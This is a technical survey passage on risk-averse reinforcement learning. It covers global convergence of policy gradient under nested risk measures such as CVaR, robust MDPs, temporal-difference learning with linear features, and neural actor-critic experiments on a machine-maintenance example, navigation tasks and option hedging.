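When the policy's randomness is inside the risk measure, always running the machine is a local minimum but not the global one. Descent from any policy that maintains the machine less than a ninth of the time ends there, at three times the optimal risk. Each percentage point of maintenance adds outcomes with a cost of 1 that fill five percentage points of the worst fifth, but it removes breakdowns that fill only half a point. When the randomness is outside the risk measure, the risk is $(4.5-3.5m)/(0.145-0.045m)$, where $m$ is the probability of maintenance. This falls as $m$ increases, all the way to the optimum at $m=1$.

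### Gradient domination in three steps

The proof that this always happens uses the opponent who reweights the transitions. For a policy $\pi$, let $\xi^\pi$ be the opponent's worst-case weights. Let $V^{\pi',\xi}$ be the expected cost of a policy $\pi'$ when the opponent uses weights $\xi$.

1. The envelope $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ does not depend on how often the policy chooses $a$. The opponent may therefore use $\xi^\pi$ against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ as well, and the result cannot exceed the worst case for $\pi^*$. So $V^{\pi^*,\xi^\pi}\le V^*$, and
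$$V^\pi-V^*\;\le\;V^{\pi,\xi^\pi}-V^{\pi^*,\xi^\pi}.$$

2. Both terms on the right are expected costs in a single ordinary MDP, whose transition probabilities are $P(s'|s,a)\,\xi^\pi_{s,a}(s')$. The performance difference lemma applies to this MDP and gives
$$V^{\pi,\xi^\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi^*,\xi^\pi}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_*(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi^*(a|s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$
where $d_*(s)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi^*$ spends in $s$ under these transitions.

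3. The gradient of the nested risk is the gradient in the same ordinary MDP. By the envelope theorem, the change in the opponent's weights has no first-order effect. The component for $\pi(a|s)$ is $d_\pi(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in $s$ under the reweighted transitions.

Replacing $d_*$ by $d_\pi$ costs at most the factor $D=\max_s d_*(s)/d_\pi(s)$, as for the expected cost. The result is gradient domination without any residuals:

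$$V^\pi(s_0)-V^*(s_0)\;\le\;D\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\pi-\bar\pi)^\top\nabla V^\pi(s_0).$$

The argument also works for convex measures that are not coherent, such as entropic risk. The opponent then incurs a penalty for distorting the probabilities, and this penalty is subtracted from the immediate cost in the ordinary MDP.

CVaR still has kinks under this objective, at policies where two possible next states have the same value. The opponent then has several optimal choices of weights, and each gives different shares of time $d_\pi(s)$. But the Q-values depend only on $V^\pi$, which is unique, so the better actions in each state are the same for all of these choices. A kink can therefore change the relative weight of the states in the gradient, but any available improvement still shows up in it.

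### Why the proof fails with action randomness inside

The first step fails when the risk measure covers the policy's choice. The opponent then reweights the pairs of action and next state, and these weights must satisfy

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(a,s')=1.$$

This condition depends on the policy, so weights valid against one policy may be invalid against another. For example, the weights against a policy that always plays A give B's outcomes a total probability of only 0.45, so an opponent facing the policy that always plays B could not use them. The two policies therefore cannot be compared in one ordinary MDP, and the residual in the bound of Huang and colleagues measures the resulting error.

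When the policy's randomness is outside the risk measure, the opponent must choose a proper probability distribution for each action. For B, the probability of a cost of 1 rises from 0.09 to 0.45, and the harmless outcome has the remaining 0.55. These probabilities do not depend on how often the policy plays B.

The coverage factor $D$ is also easier to control, because the reweighted probabilities sum to 1 under every policy, unlike in Huang and colleagues' bound. If the starting state is uniform over $S$ states, $D$ is therefore at most $S/(1-\gamma)$, the same limit as for the expected cost.

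### How many steps the theorem requires

Zhang and colleagues turn gradient domination into a convergence theorem for projected gradient descent. The policy is a table of action probabilities, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm knows the exact gradient at every step. Their exploration assumption is that every policy spends at least a share $1/M$ of its time in each state under its own worst-case transitions. With $A$ actions and step size $(1-\gamma)^3/(2AM)$, the best policy found in the first $K$ steps is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum if

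$$K\;\ge\;\frac{16\,A\,M^4}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The theorem does not require the nested risk to be smooth, so it covers CVaR. At a kink, the algorithm puts any of the opponent's optimal weights into the gradient formula.

The proof requires slightly more than the assumption. It compares two successive policies, and the older one must also visit every state under the worst-case transitions for the newer one. The assumption and this extra condition both hold, with $M=1/\big((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)\big)$, if the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability $\mu(s)$.

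For the machine with a uniform start, $M=20$, and the bound (calculated after dividing all costs by 10) is about five trillion steps to find a policy within 1 of the optimal risk of 10. Far fewer steps were enough when Zhang and colleagues tested the exact gradient with entropic risk on 14 states arranged in a circle. It found the optimal policy in 67 to 234 steps in all seven settings. They used a step size of 0.1, although the theorem covers only step sizes below 0.012 for a problem of this size.

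For the expected cost, the same proof gives $M^2$ instead of $M^4$. Under nested risk, the opponent responds to each change in the policy, so the states that mattered when the algorithm computed the gradient may matter less afterwards. The proof uses a smaller step to compensate. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of $M^2$ is necessary or comes only from the method of proof.

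### The equivalence with robust MDPs

The outside objective gives the same problem as a robust MDP with a separate uncertainty set for each state and action. Each set contains the distributions $P(\cdot|s,a)\,\xi$ with $\xi$ in the envelope. The opponent sees the chosen action and picks a distribution from the set for that state and action, independently of its choices for other states and actions.

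Zhang and colleagues prove that each policy, randomised or not, has the same value in both problems. Their theorem also covers "soft" robust MDPs, which allow any distribution but penalise deviations from the model, as in the dual form of entropic risk. A similar equivalence holds when the risk measure includes action randomness, but the set of distributions then generally depends on the policy, unlike in standard robust MDPs.

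Because of this equivalence, the convergence theorem also applies to robust control. Someone who estimates the transition probabilities from data and draws a separate confidence region around each estimate can therefore use policy gradient to optimize worst-case performance without getting stuck at a suboptimal stationary point.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) studies a harder class, in which the opponent must fix a state's transition probabilities before seeing which action the policy draws. Suppose there are two actions, and the opponent chooses which one leads to a cost of 1 and which to a cost of 0. A policy that always picks the same action then incurs a cost of 1, whereas one that picks each action with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.5. The optimal policy may therefore have to randomise, which is never necessary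 when the opponent sees the action first.

This example also shows why ordinary gradient descent has difficulties here. Near the fair coin, the worst case switches from one action to the other whenever the policy crosses 50%, so a fixed step size can carry the policy back and forth. Wang and colleagues analyse a smoothed version of the worst-case cost $\Phi$, called its Moreau envelope:

$$\tilde\Phi(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\big\{\Phi(\pi')+\ell\,\|\pi-\pi'\|^2\big\},\qquad \ell=\frac{2\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

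The distance from the optimal value is provably at most a constant times the size of the gradient of $\tilde\Phi$. The constant contains a coverage factor like $D$.

The algorithm's inner loop finds the worst transition probabilities for the current policy to within a tolerance that shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ each round. The outer loop then holds these probabilities fixed and takes one projected gradient step. Early rounds can therefore take little computation, because they need only a rough estimate of the worst probabilities.

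Wang and colleagues state that if the inner loop is accurate enough, the outer loop finds the global optimum even when the uncertainty sets of different states are linked. Solving robust MDPs with arbitrary uncertainty sets is still NP-hard. The three steps above are not enough to prove Wang and colleagues' claim, because they show only that no single transition model creates a suboptimal stationary point. The maximum of several functions can have a suboptimal local minimum even if none of the functions has one.

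### When the two objectives share an optimal policy

An optimum of the outside objective is also an optimum of the inside objective if the risk measure is mixture quasiconcave. For costs, this means that a random choice between two gambles is never less risky than the safer of the two:

$$\rho(\text{mixture of }X\text{ and }Y)\;\ge\;\min\{\rho(X),\rho(Y)\}.$$

Randomising then cannot beat the best single action in any state, so the inside objective has an optimal deterministic policy. Deterministic policies have the same value under both objectives. The optimal values are therefore equal, and any deterministic policy that is optimal for one objective is also optimal for the other.

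CVaR and entropic risk have this property because they are concave in the mixing probability. Expectiles have it because the expectile of a mixture lies between those of its parts. For these measures, policy gradient can get stuck on the inside objective because of the path it takes through randomised policies, but it can reach the same optimum through the outside objective without getting stuck.

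A policy that is nearly optimal under the outside objective may still randomise a little, and its risk can be higher with the randomness inside. With arms A and B, a policy that plays B 95% of the time has a risk of 0.4525 with the randomness outside and 0.553 with it inside. One improvement step of policy iteration removes this gap by producing a deterministic policy, which has the same value under both objectives and is at least as good as the original policy under the outside objective.

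For measures that are not mixture quasiconcave, the two objectives can have different optima. In Çavuş and Ruszczyński's organ-transplant model, averaging outside the risk measure removes the advantage of the monthly lottery, and the best achievable value falls from 427.6 risk-adjusted months to 424.7, the value of an immediate transplant. The coin toss in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* also loses its advantage, because averaging over the coin outside the risk measure raises its risk from 1.2 to 1.4.

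The optima can also differ if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, a common way to encourage exploration. The optimal policy then randomises even under CVaR, and the risk measure treats that randomness differently in the two cases.

### Expected conditional risk measures

A second way to guarantee global convergence is to change what the risk measure applies to. Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, use expected conditional risk measures, which assess each step's cost as seen one step earlier and average over everything before that:

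$$c_0+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[\rho(c_t\,|\,s_0,\dots,s_{t-1})\big],\qquad \rho=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With this objective, the risk-averse problem becomes an expected-cost problem in a larger MDP. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is a minimum over a threshold. The decision maker chooses the threshold $q'$ for the next cost together with the current action, and the next state includes it. After the first step, the cost of choosing $(a,q')$ in state $(s,q)$ is

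$$(1-\lambda)\,c(s,a)+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\big(c(s,a)-q\big)_++\gamma\lambda q'.$$

The trap between arms A and B disappears, although the policy's randomness still affects the CVaR. The enlarged policy has a separate action rule for each threshold, so it can learn to choose B at a threshold of 0 and A at 0.5, then shift probability to the lower threshold. The method does not extend to nested CVaR, because the quantity compared with the threshold there includes the risk of the whole future, so the total is no longer an ordinary expectation.

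The threshold can be restricted to the possible costs if there are finitely many of them. Otherwise Yu and Ying divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $I$ equal parts and show that the optimal value changes by at most $\epsilon$ if

$$I\;\ge\;\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)\frac{\lambda\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}.$$

For pure CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this requires 1,890 parts.

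An earlier version of the paper proved global convergence for ordinary policy gradients. The revised version studies natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. It also adds an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, which rewards randomness and keeps the policy from settling too early. For a softmax policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its parameters, the update after the first step is

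$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_k^{\,\omega}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{(1-\omega)\,Q_k}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $Q_k$ includes the bonus and $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. A larger learning rate gives a smaller $\omega$. Yu and Ying prove that, with exact Q-values, the error shrinks by the factor $1-(1-\omega)(1-\gamma)$ in every iteration. The policy for the first step has a slightly different cost and its own learning rate, and it converges at the same speed if the two rates are compatible.

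At $\omega=0$ the old policy drops out of the update and the factor is $\gamma$, the same as for value iteration. The bonus shifts the optimum slightly, but the shift is negligible for small enough $\tau$. The number of iterations hardly depends on the number of states, because the natural gradient does not multiply a state's update by how often the policy visits it. This multiplication produces the factor $M$ in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

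The convergence result is stronger than the one for nested risk, but it applies to a different objective. In the machine example, always running the machine has a risk of 41.28 under the expected conditional risk measure with $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, compared with 31.03 under nested CVaR. The expected conditional risk measure uses a breakdown probability of 0.5 to evaluate each step from the good state, but the real probability of 0.1 to compute how often the machine is in that state. Nested CVaR uses 0.5 for both, so the higher breakdown probability also makes the machine more likely to be out of operation at the next step.

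Now suppose that the machine wears before it breaks down. Running it leads with probability 0.1 to a worn state, which has zero cost and is always followed by a breakdown. The cost of every step is now known one step in advance, so the conditional CVaR of each cost is the cost itself, and the expected conditional risk of always running the machine equals its expected cost. Nested CVaR still raises the probability of wear from 0.1 to 0.5, because it includes the future value of the worn state. The two objectives are therefore not interchangeable for a decision maker who worries about slow deterioration.

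### A surrogate gradient

The gradient of the outside objective still requires reweighted transitions, because the shares of time $d_\pi(s)$ refer to the system that the opponent controls. Luo and Delage avoid them by replacing $d_\pi$ with any fixed distribution $d$ that gives every state a positive probability. They also hold the Q-values constant when they differentiate. For a softmax policy with one parameter $\theta(s,a)$ per state and action, the update is

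$$\theta(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\theta(s,a)-\eta\,d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big).$$

Each gradient step raises the probability of actions that are less risky than the policy's average and lowers the probability of riskier ones. In a tabular policy, each state has its own parameters, so changing $d$ affects only the speed of learning in each state. Luo and Delage prove that $V^\pi$ converges to $V^*$ in every state if costs lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta\le(1-\gamma)/5$.

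The proof combines policy iteration with gradient descent. With the Q-values held fixed, the average $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ is a smooth function of the parameters, and the bound on $\eta$ ensures that each gradient step lowers it or leaves it unchanged in every state. Following the new policy for one time step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as good as following the old one throughout. Because the risk measure is monotone, following the new policy forever is also at least as good, as in policy iteration. The values therefore never increase from one gradient step to the next, and they converge to a limit.

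It remains to show that this limit is optimal. Luo and Delage show that each step lowers the average value under $d$ by at least $\eta/2$ times the squared norm of the surrogate gradient. The values cannot fall below zero, so the surrogate gradient must shrink to zero. The usual proof that gradients vanish does not apply here, because the surrogate gradient is not the gradient of any fixed objective.

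Because $\pi(a|s)$ multiplies each update, a softmax gradient can also vanish when a good action becomes very rare. Suppose some action remained strictly better than the limiting policy. Its probability would have to approach zero while the parameters of the actions that replaced it grew without bound. But the updates to those parameters would eventually add up to a negative number at every step, so the sum of the parameters could not grow. This contradiction rules out a suboptimal limit.

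The argument uses the monotonicity and contraction of the Bellman operator, not the shape of the risk envelope. The same idea therefore applies to other nested risk measures, as Luo and Delage note.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the method can be slow even in a tiny problem. With a single decision between arms A and B and the largest permitted step size, 0.2, the method takes about 5,400 updates to raise the probability of B from 50% to 99%, and about 50,000 to raise it from 50% to 99.9%. A policy that starts with B at 1% needs about 5,400 updates to reach 50%.

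The theorem also assumes that the algorithm knows the current policy's exact Q-values at every update. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption about the gradient. With a known model, policy iteration can use the same Q-values to switch directly to the best actions, and it usually reaches the optimum much sooner. The theorems are useful mainly because they rule out one possible cause of failure. If a gradient method ends at a bad policy under the outside objective in a small problem with full exploration, the cause must be inaccurate estimates, unsuitable step sizes or too little training time.

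### Should a policy's own randomness count as risk?

Luo and Delage give two reasons for leaving out the randomness in the policy's choice of action. Counting it makes exploration look dangerous, and some optimal policy is deterministic, so the randomness should disappear by the end of training. The machine example supports the first reason. Maintenance is the safe choice, but when a policy that always runs the machine is changed to maintain it occasionally, the inside risk rises from 31.03 to as much as 32.54. The increase comes only from the uncertainty about which action the policy will choose.

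The argument is weaker for a policy that stays random after training. Suppose that one action always costs 0 and another always costs 10, and the policy picks the expensive one with probability 0.1. The resulting cost is the gamble $Z$ from the first section, which has a CVaR of 5 at $\alpha=0.2$. The outside objective gives it a risk of 1, its mean. For the person who bears the cost, it makes no difference whether the bad outcome came from the environment or from the policy's random choice. The inside objective measures the risk this person faces at each step, and the outside objective understates it.

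Zhang and colleagues write that, under their definition, the value of a randomised policy is no longer a time-consistent dynamic risk measure of the total reward. This seems too strong for coherent measures. For a fixed policy, the average over actions of the separate risks is itself monotone, convex, translation equivariant and positively homogeneous, so nesting it gives a coherent and time-consistent measure of the total reward. However, action-dependent costs with the same distribution can have different risks, because the risk depends on whether the action or the next state produced the uncertainty.

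For CVaR and expectiles, the practical approach is to train with the policy's randomness outside the risk measure and deploy the resulting deterministic policy. Both objectives give that policy the same risk. If the deployed policy has to stay random, for example because inspections must be unpredictable, its operator should evaluate it with the randomness inside the risk measure. Policy gradient on that objective is not guaranteed in general to find the best such policy.

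## What guarantees remain when values and policies are approximated?

Few guarantees remain once an algorithm approximates the value function. With linear features, a temporal-difference method provably finds an approximate value function for a fixed policy, but only if the risk measure is mild relative to the discount factor. For neural networks, theorems show that a good approximation exists, but only experiments suggest that training finds one or leads to a good policy.

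### Why a projection can undo the contraction

A table with one number per state is impossible in large problems. For example, a company can distribute 100 identical vehicles over 50 locations in more than $10^{39}$ ways, and each of them is a different state. The usual remedy is to describe each state by a few known features $\varphi_j(s)$ and to approximate its value by a weighted sum:

$$V(s)\approx\sum_j r_j\,\varphi_j(s).$$

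The algorithm stores only the weights $r_j$, but the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is usually not a weighted sum of features. The algorithm therefore projects it, replacing it with the closest such sum. Although the Bellman operator shrinks the largest difference between two value functions, the projection can increase it.

This happens, for example, with the machine that always runs if the only feature is 1 in the good state and 2.5 in the broken one. The machine spends 10/11 of its time in the good state, and the projection weights each state by the time spent there. If two value functions differ by 1 in both states and $\gamma=0.9$, the Bellman operator reduces the difference to 0.9 in both. The projection then changes it to 0.69 in the good state and 1.73 in the broken one.

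For the expected cost, measuring distance differently restores the contraction. Let $d(s)$ be the long-run share of time the system spends in state $s$ under the policy, and let $\|V\|_d^2=\sum_s d(s)V(s)^2$. The projection never increases this distance, because it picks the closest point under it. Averaging over next states doesn't increase it either, because a system that starts with the shares $d$ still has them one step later. In the example, the projected equation has the solution $r=6.85$, which gives values of 6.85 and 17.12. The correct values are 8.26 and 17.43.

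Under nested risk the averaging step can fail, because the reweighted transitions do not preserve the shares $d$. At $\alpha=0.2$, each run breaks the machine with probability one half under these transitions, so the machine would be broken a third of the time instead of an eleventh. The projected equation then has no solution. For positive $r$ it becomes $r=1.54+1.108\,r$, which no positive $r$ satisfies, and no $r\le0$ solves the projected equation either. Alternating between the Bellman operator and the projection makes the estimates grow without limit, eventually by about 11% per round.

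### A condition on the distortion

Köse and Ruszczyński (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, prove when this cannot happen. Let $\Phi r$ be the vector of approximate values, $\rho(\Phi r)$ the one-step risk from every state, and $L$ the projection that minimises $\|\cdot\|_d$. Their projected equation for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Phi r=L\big(c_\pi+\gamma\,\rho(\Phi r)\big).$$

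The condition depends on a distortion coefficient $\chi$, the largest relative change in any transition probability that the risk envelope allows. In terms of the weights, $\chi$ is the largest value of $|\xi_s(s')-1|$. The equation determines exactly one approximate value function if

$$\gamma\sqrt{1+\chi}<1.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the risks of two value functions differ by a reweighted average of their difference $h$, for some weights $\xi_s$ in the envelope. Therefore

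$$\|\rho(V)-\rho(W)\|_d^2\le\sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)\,\xi_s(s')\,h(s')^2\le(1+\chi)\,\|h\|_d^2 .$$

The first inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The second holds because each weight is at most $1+\chi$ and the real transitions preserve $d$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and projecting gives a contraction with factor $\gamma\sqrt{1+\chi}$.

This argument uses only an upper bound on the weights. For CVaR, $1/\alpha$ can therefore replace $1+\chi$, and the condition becomes $\alpha>\gamma^2$. For the first-order semideviation, $\chi$ is less than $\kappa$, so $\kappa\le1/\gamma^2-1$ is enough.

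| Discount factor $\gamma$ | CVaR level $\alpha$ must exceed | Semideviation $\kappa$ may be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.02 |

These are mild levels of caution. At $\gamma=0.95$, the theorem covers CVaR only if it ignores less than the best tenth of outcomes.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At $\alpha=0.2$, $\gamma/\sqrt\alpha$ is about 2.01, twice the limit, but the projected equation still has exactly one solution if the feature of the broken machine is 1.2 instead of 2.5. The solution gives values of 26.1 and 31.3, compared with the correct 31.0 and 37.9. When the condition fails, whether the equation has a solution depends on the features, and a user with a large problem has no simple way to check.

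Where the condition holds, the contraction also limits the approximation error. Let $b=\gamma\sqrt{1+\chi}$. The solution is then at most $1/\sqrt{1-b^2}$ times as far from $V^\pi$ as the closest weighted sum of features, by a standard argument for the expected cost that also applies here. For $b=0.95$, this factor is 3.2.

### Temporal-difference learning for a fixed policy

The basic algorithm follows the system under the policy and corrects the weights after every visited state $s_t$:

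$$\delta_t=\varphi(s_t)^\top r_t-c(s_t)-\gamma\hat\rho_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-\eta_t\,\varphi(s_t)\,\delta_t .$$

Here $\hat\rho_t$ is a random estimate of the risk of the next state's approximate value, and it must be correct on average. A single observed next state is not enough to compute such an estimate, so Köse and Ruszczyński use a mini-batch risk measure as the objective, as Ruszczyński and Zhang later did.

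Under the condition above, every limit point of the weights solves the projected equation with probability 1. If the features are linearly independent, the solution is unique and the weights converge to it. The theorem also requires that:

- the step sizes satisfy the two standard conditions and change slowly,
- the noise in $\hat\rho_t$ has bounded variance,
- the long-run shares of time do not depend on the starting state,
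- the weights stay bounded, which the algorithm can enforce by projecting them onto a bounded set that contains a solution.

The proof shows that the average update reduces the squared distance between $r$ and a solution. It also shows that the sampling noise averages out, as do the differences between how often the states are actually visited and their long-run shares $d$.

The theorem covers evaluating a fixed policy, not finding a better one. Changing the policy changes the shares $d$, and with them the projection and the equation that the algorithm solves. The regret bound for Ruszczyński and Zhang's multipattern method covers learning a policy with features, but it assumes that the features represent the one-step risk exactly.

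A multi-step version spreads each correction over earlier states as well. It replaces $\varphi(s_t)$ in the update with a running sum,

$$z_t=\lambda\gamma z_{t-1}+\varphi(s_t),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

in which the features of past states fade at the rate $\lambda\gamma$. At $\lambda=0$ this is the basic method. For the multi-step version, Köse and Ruszczyński prove convergence under the stricter condition $\gamma(1+\chi)<1$. At $\gamma=0.95$ this allows a semideviation with $\kappa$ of about 0.05. It almost excludes CVaR, because $\chi$ is at least 1 whenever CVaR can ignore a possible next state entirely, and then $\gamma$ must be below 1/2.

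The multi-step method generally converges to a different approximation. This also happens for the expected cost, although Köse and Ruszczyński write that it does not. For the machine with features 1 and 2.5, the approximate expected cost from the good state is 6.85 at $\lambda=0$ and 7.76 at $\lambda=1$. The choice of $\lambda$ makes no difference if the features can represent $V^\pi$ exactly.

### Fifty locations and a changing policy

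Köse and Ruszczyński tested the methods on a fleet of vehicles at 50 locations. In every period, random demand for transport between the locations appears. The company then decides which vehicles to send loaded, which to move empty and which to leave where they are, and it loses any demand it cannot serve. The features are the numbers of vehicles at each location, so each weight is the approximate value of having one more vehicle there. A linear program finds the best decision given these values.

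The risk measure was the first-order semideviation with $\kappa=1$, applied to four sampled demands per period, and $\gamma$ was 0.95. The risk-neutral method also averaged over four samples. On a trajectory of 20,000 periods, the risk-averse methods earned a higher average profit in the long run at $\lambda=0$, 0.5 and 0.9, with the largest advantage at $\lambda=0$. Over 207 shorter runs, the distribution of profit after 200 periods was also better with risk aversion.

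Surprisingly, a risk-averse method earned the highest average profit, which it does not optimise. Köse and Ruszczyński suggest that risk aversion makes the method less sensitive to errors in the linear approximation, much as Ruszczyński and Zhang suggested for their bandit problem. Köse and Ruszczyński do not report the nested risk of the learned policies, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the methods achieved their own objective.

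The convergence theorems do not apply to this experiment. The current weights define the policy, so the policy changes after every update. The risk measure is also too strong. With four samples and $\kappa=1$, it can multiply the probability of a rare outcome by almost 1.75, and $0.95\sqrt{1.75}\approx1.26$ exceeds 1. Köse and Ruszczyński write that they leave out the projection because the feature space has full dimension, and they conclude that the method solves the same equation for every $\lambda$. That conclusion does not follow, because 50 features cannot represent every function of so many states.

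### What the neural approximation theorem establishes

Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, replace the features with two neural networks, a critic and an actor. Their method covers finite horizons and convex one-step measures, including non-coherent ones.

The critic learns by nested simulation. From each sampled state, the algorithm simulates many actions and next states, computes the one-step risk of the sum of the cost and the critic's value for the next state, and trains the critic to predict the result. It then holds the critic fixed and updates the actor along an estimated policy gradient. The risk measure accounts for the randomness in the actor's choice of action.

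Their approximation theorem states that, for a fixed policy and any $\epsilon>0$, some neural network is within $\epsilon$ of the policy's value function at every state and time. The proof works backwards from the last period. A network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and an error of at most $\epsilon$ in the next period's values changes the current risk by at most $\epsilon$. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the errors in the individual periods.

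Coache and Jaimungal's proof requires the value to change continuously with the state, an assumption their theorem does not state. They show that the risk changes continuously with the random cost, but the value can still jump from one state to a nearby one. If it jumps by 100 at the edge of a cliff, any continuous function is wrong by at least 50 somewhere near the edge. Random movement often smooths out such jumps, as it does in their cliff example.

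Even with this repair, the theorem shows only that suitable network parameters exist. Training minimises a nonconvex loss on a limited sample and may end at other parameters. In a discounted problem, if the network's values are within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state, the policy that picks the best action under those values is within $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. The proof needs only the contraction property. But the bound is $198\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$, and a low training loss does not limit the error in states that the simulation rarely visits.

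Even with an accurate critic and an exact gradient, the actor can end up with a policy that is not optimal, because the policy's randomness counts as risk, as the bandit examples showed. Coache and Jaimungal acknowledged this in 2022 and said that convergence of such actor-critic algorithms to an optimal policy was still an open challenge.

Coache and Jaimungal tested the method on a trading problem, an option-hedging problem and a rover that travels along a cliff. More cautious risk measures kept the rover further from the edge and reduced large losses in trading. These results are plausible, but they did not compare the learned policies with exactly computed optima. The method also requires a lot of computation. With their settings of 300 episodes and 1,000 inner transitions per state, one update in a ten-period problem uses three million simulated transitions. Training took up to 24 hours.

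The later method by Coache and colleagues avoids the inner simulation because its critic learns value-at-risk and CVaR by minimising a joint score over ordinary trajectories. If the score is strictly consistent, the correct pair is the only minimiser of the expected score for each state. The algorithm therefore has the right target, but this does not guarantee that a network trained on samples gets close to it.

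### Four problems with a known hazard

Luo and Delage tested their actor-critic algorithms on problems with a hazardous region and a safer alternative, so it was easy to see whether a policy avoided risk.

| Problem | Hazard | Expectile level $\tau$ | CVaR level $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The shortest path crosses a cell with a random cost between −20 and 20 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Cliffwalk | The agent may slide towards a cliff, where a fall costs 100 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
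| LunarLander | Random noise in every step spent in the right half of the screen | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Inverted Pendulum | Random noise in every step with the cart to the right of the centre | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The experiments use tables for the first two problems and neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units for the last two. All results are averages over ten random seeds. The risk-neutral baselines are Q-learning and expected policy gradient, which averages over all actions in a state instead of only the sampled one. The risk-averse baselines are the method by Coache and colleagues and an earlier expectile method based on PPO, a policy gradient algorithm.

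The new algorithms and PPO all learned the safe path in the maze and on the cliff. The new algorithms learned faster, probably because they reuse past transitions, while PPO discards its data after each policy update.

The results with neural networks were more mixed. In LunarLander, the expectile algorithm spent more time on the quiet side than the risk-neutral baseline and did better in its worst episodes. The CVaR algorithm also favoured the quiet side, but it performed slightly worse than the baseline overall, and Luo and Delage found it hard to tune. With the pendulum, both algorithms stayed in the quiet region more than the baseline did. The PPO method failed to learn a reasonable policy in either problem, and the method by Coache and colleagues generally performed poorly.

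Both neural algorithms performed worse when the risk level was too strict. For CVaR, Luo and Delage tried $\alpha=0.5$, 0.7 and 0.9, and in both problems selected 0.9, the least strict, which ignores only the best tenth of outcomes. They suggest that a very cautious agent explores too little because it is uncertain about the environment, but they did not test this. So it is unclear whether the algorithm can optimise nested CVaR at the strict levels that motivate its use.

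The evaluation does not measure the nested risk either, because it is difficult to estimate. For LunarLander and the pendulum, Luo and Delage report the average of the three worst returns among 15 test episodes, which estimates static CVaR. The experiments show that the agents learned to avoid a visible hazard, but not how close they came to the optimal nested risk.

The theorem for the surrogate gradient assumes exact Q-values and separate policy parameters for each state. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the proof that the values never get worse does not cover it. For continuous actions, as in the pendulum problem, Luo and Delage show that the surrogate gradient of a Gaussian policy's mean becomes the standard deterministic policy gradient as the variance shrinks to zero. This supports the choice of update but does not prove convergence.

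### Hedging an option over 252 days

The largest test is a hedging problem in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*. A trader sells a one-year call option, worth about 12 dollars, on a basket of four bank stocks and trades the stocks every day to limit the possible loss. The prices come from a simulation calibrated to ten years of market data, and each trade costs 0.1% of its value. The paper compares policies trained for nested CVaR with six scores against policies trained for the static CVaR of the final loss.

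The table below shows the results in dollars on 10,000 simulated paths at $\alpha=0.05$. The nested policy is the one trained with a logarithmic score, and the last two rows apply the same one-year policies to options with a shorter maturity.

| | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −1.11 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation | 1.71 | 2.64 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, one year | 4.89 | 4.16 |
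| Average loss in the worst 5%, six months | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, two months | 3.58 | 4.63 |

The static policy has the lower tail loss over the full year, the objective it was trained for. The nested policy earns less on average but controls risk better over the shorter horizons, as one would expect from a measure applied every day. However, comparing static tail losses cannot show that the nested policy is optimal for nested CVaR.

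The critic's estimate of the option position's CVaR, nested daily, was 137 dollars, more than eight times the static CVaR of about 16. As a check, a second critic trained by nested simulation for the same policy gave 150. With a different score, called "rational", the first method gave 108 and the check gave 154. The second critic is also an approximation, but the 30% gap with the "rational" score suggests that a strictly consistent score can still lead to a large underestimate in practice.

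Training was stable only with separate networks for each of the 252 days and a procedure that trains them backwards in groups, shifting the values down between groups. Without the shift, the risk accumulates over the days until the values reach a region where the score is almost flat. The shift subtracts a constant, which does not change the best actions because of translation equivariance. The training loss usually diverged without the shift or with a single network.

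The choice of score also affected the policies. Scores more sensitive to extreme losses did better at $\alpha=0.05$ and 0.025, while less sensitive ones did better at 0.075 and 0.01. The study fixed its random seed and does not report how much the results vary between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

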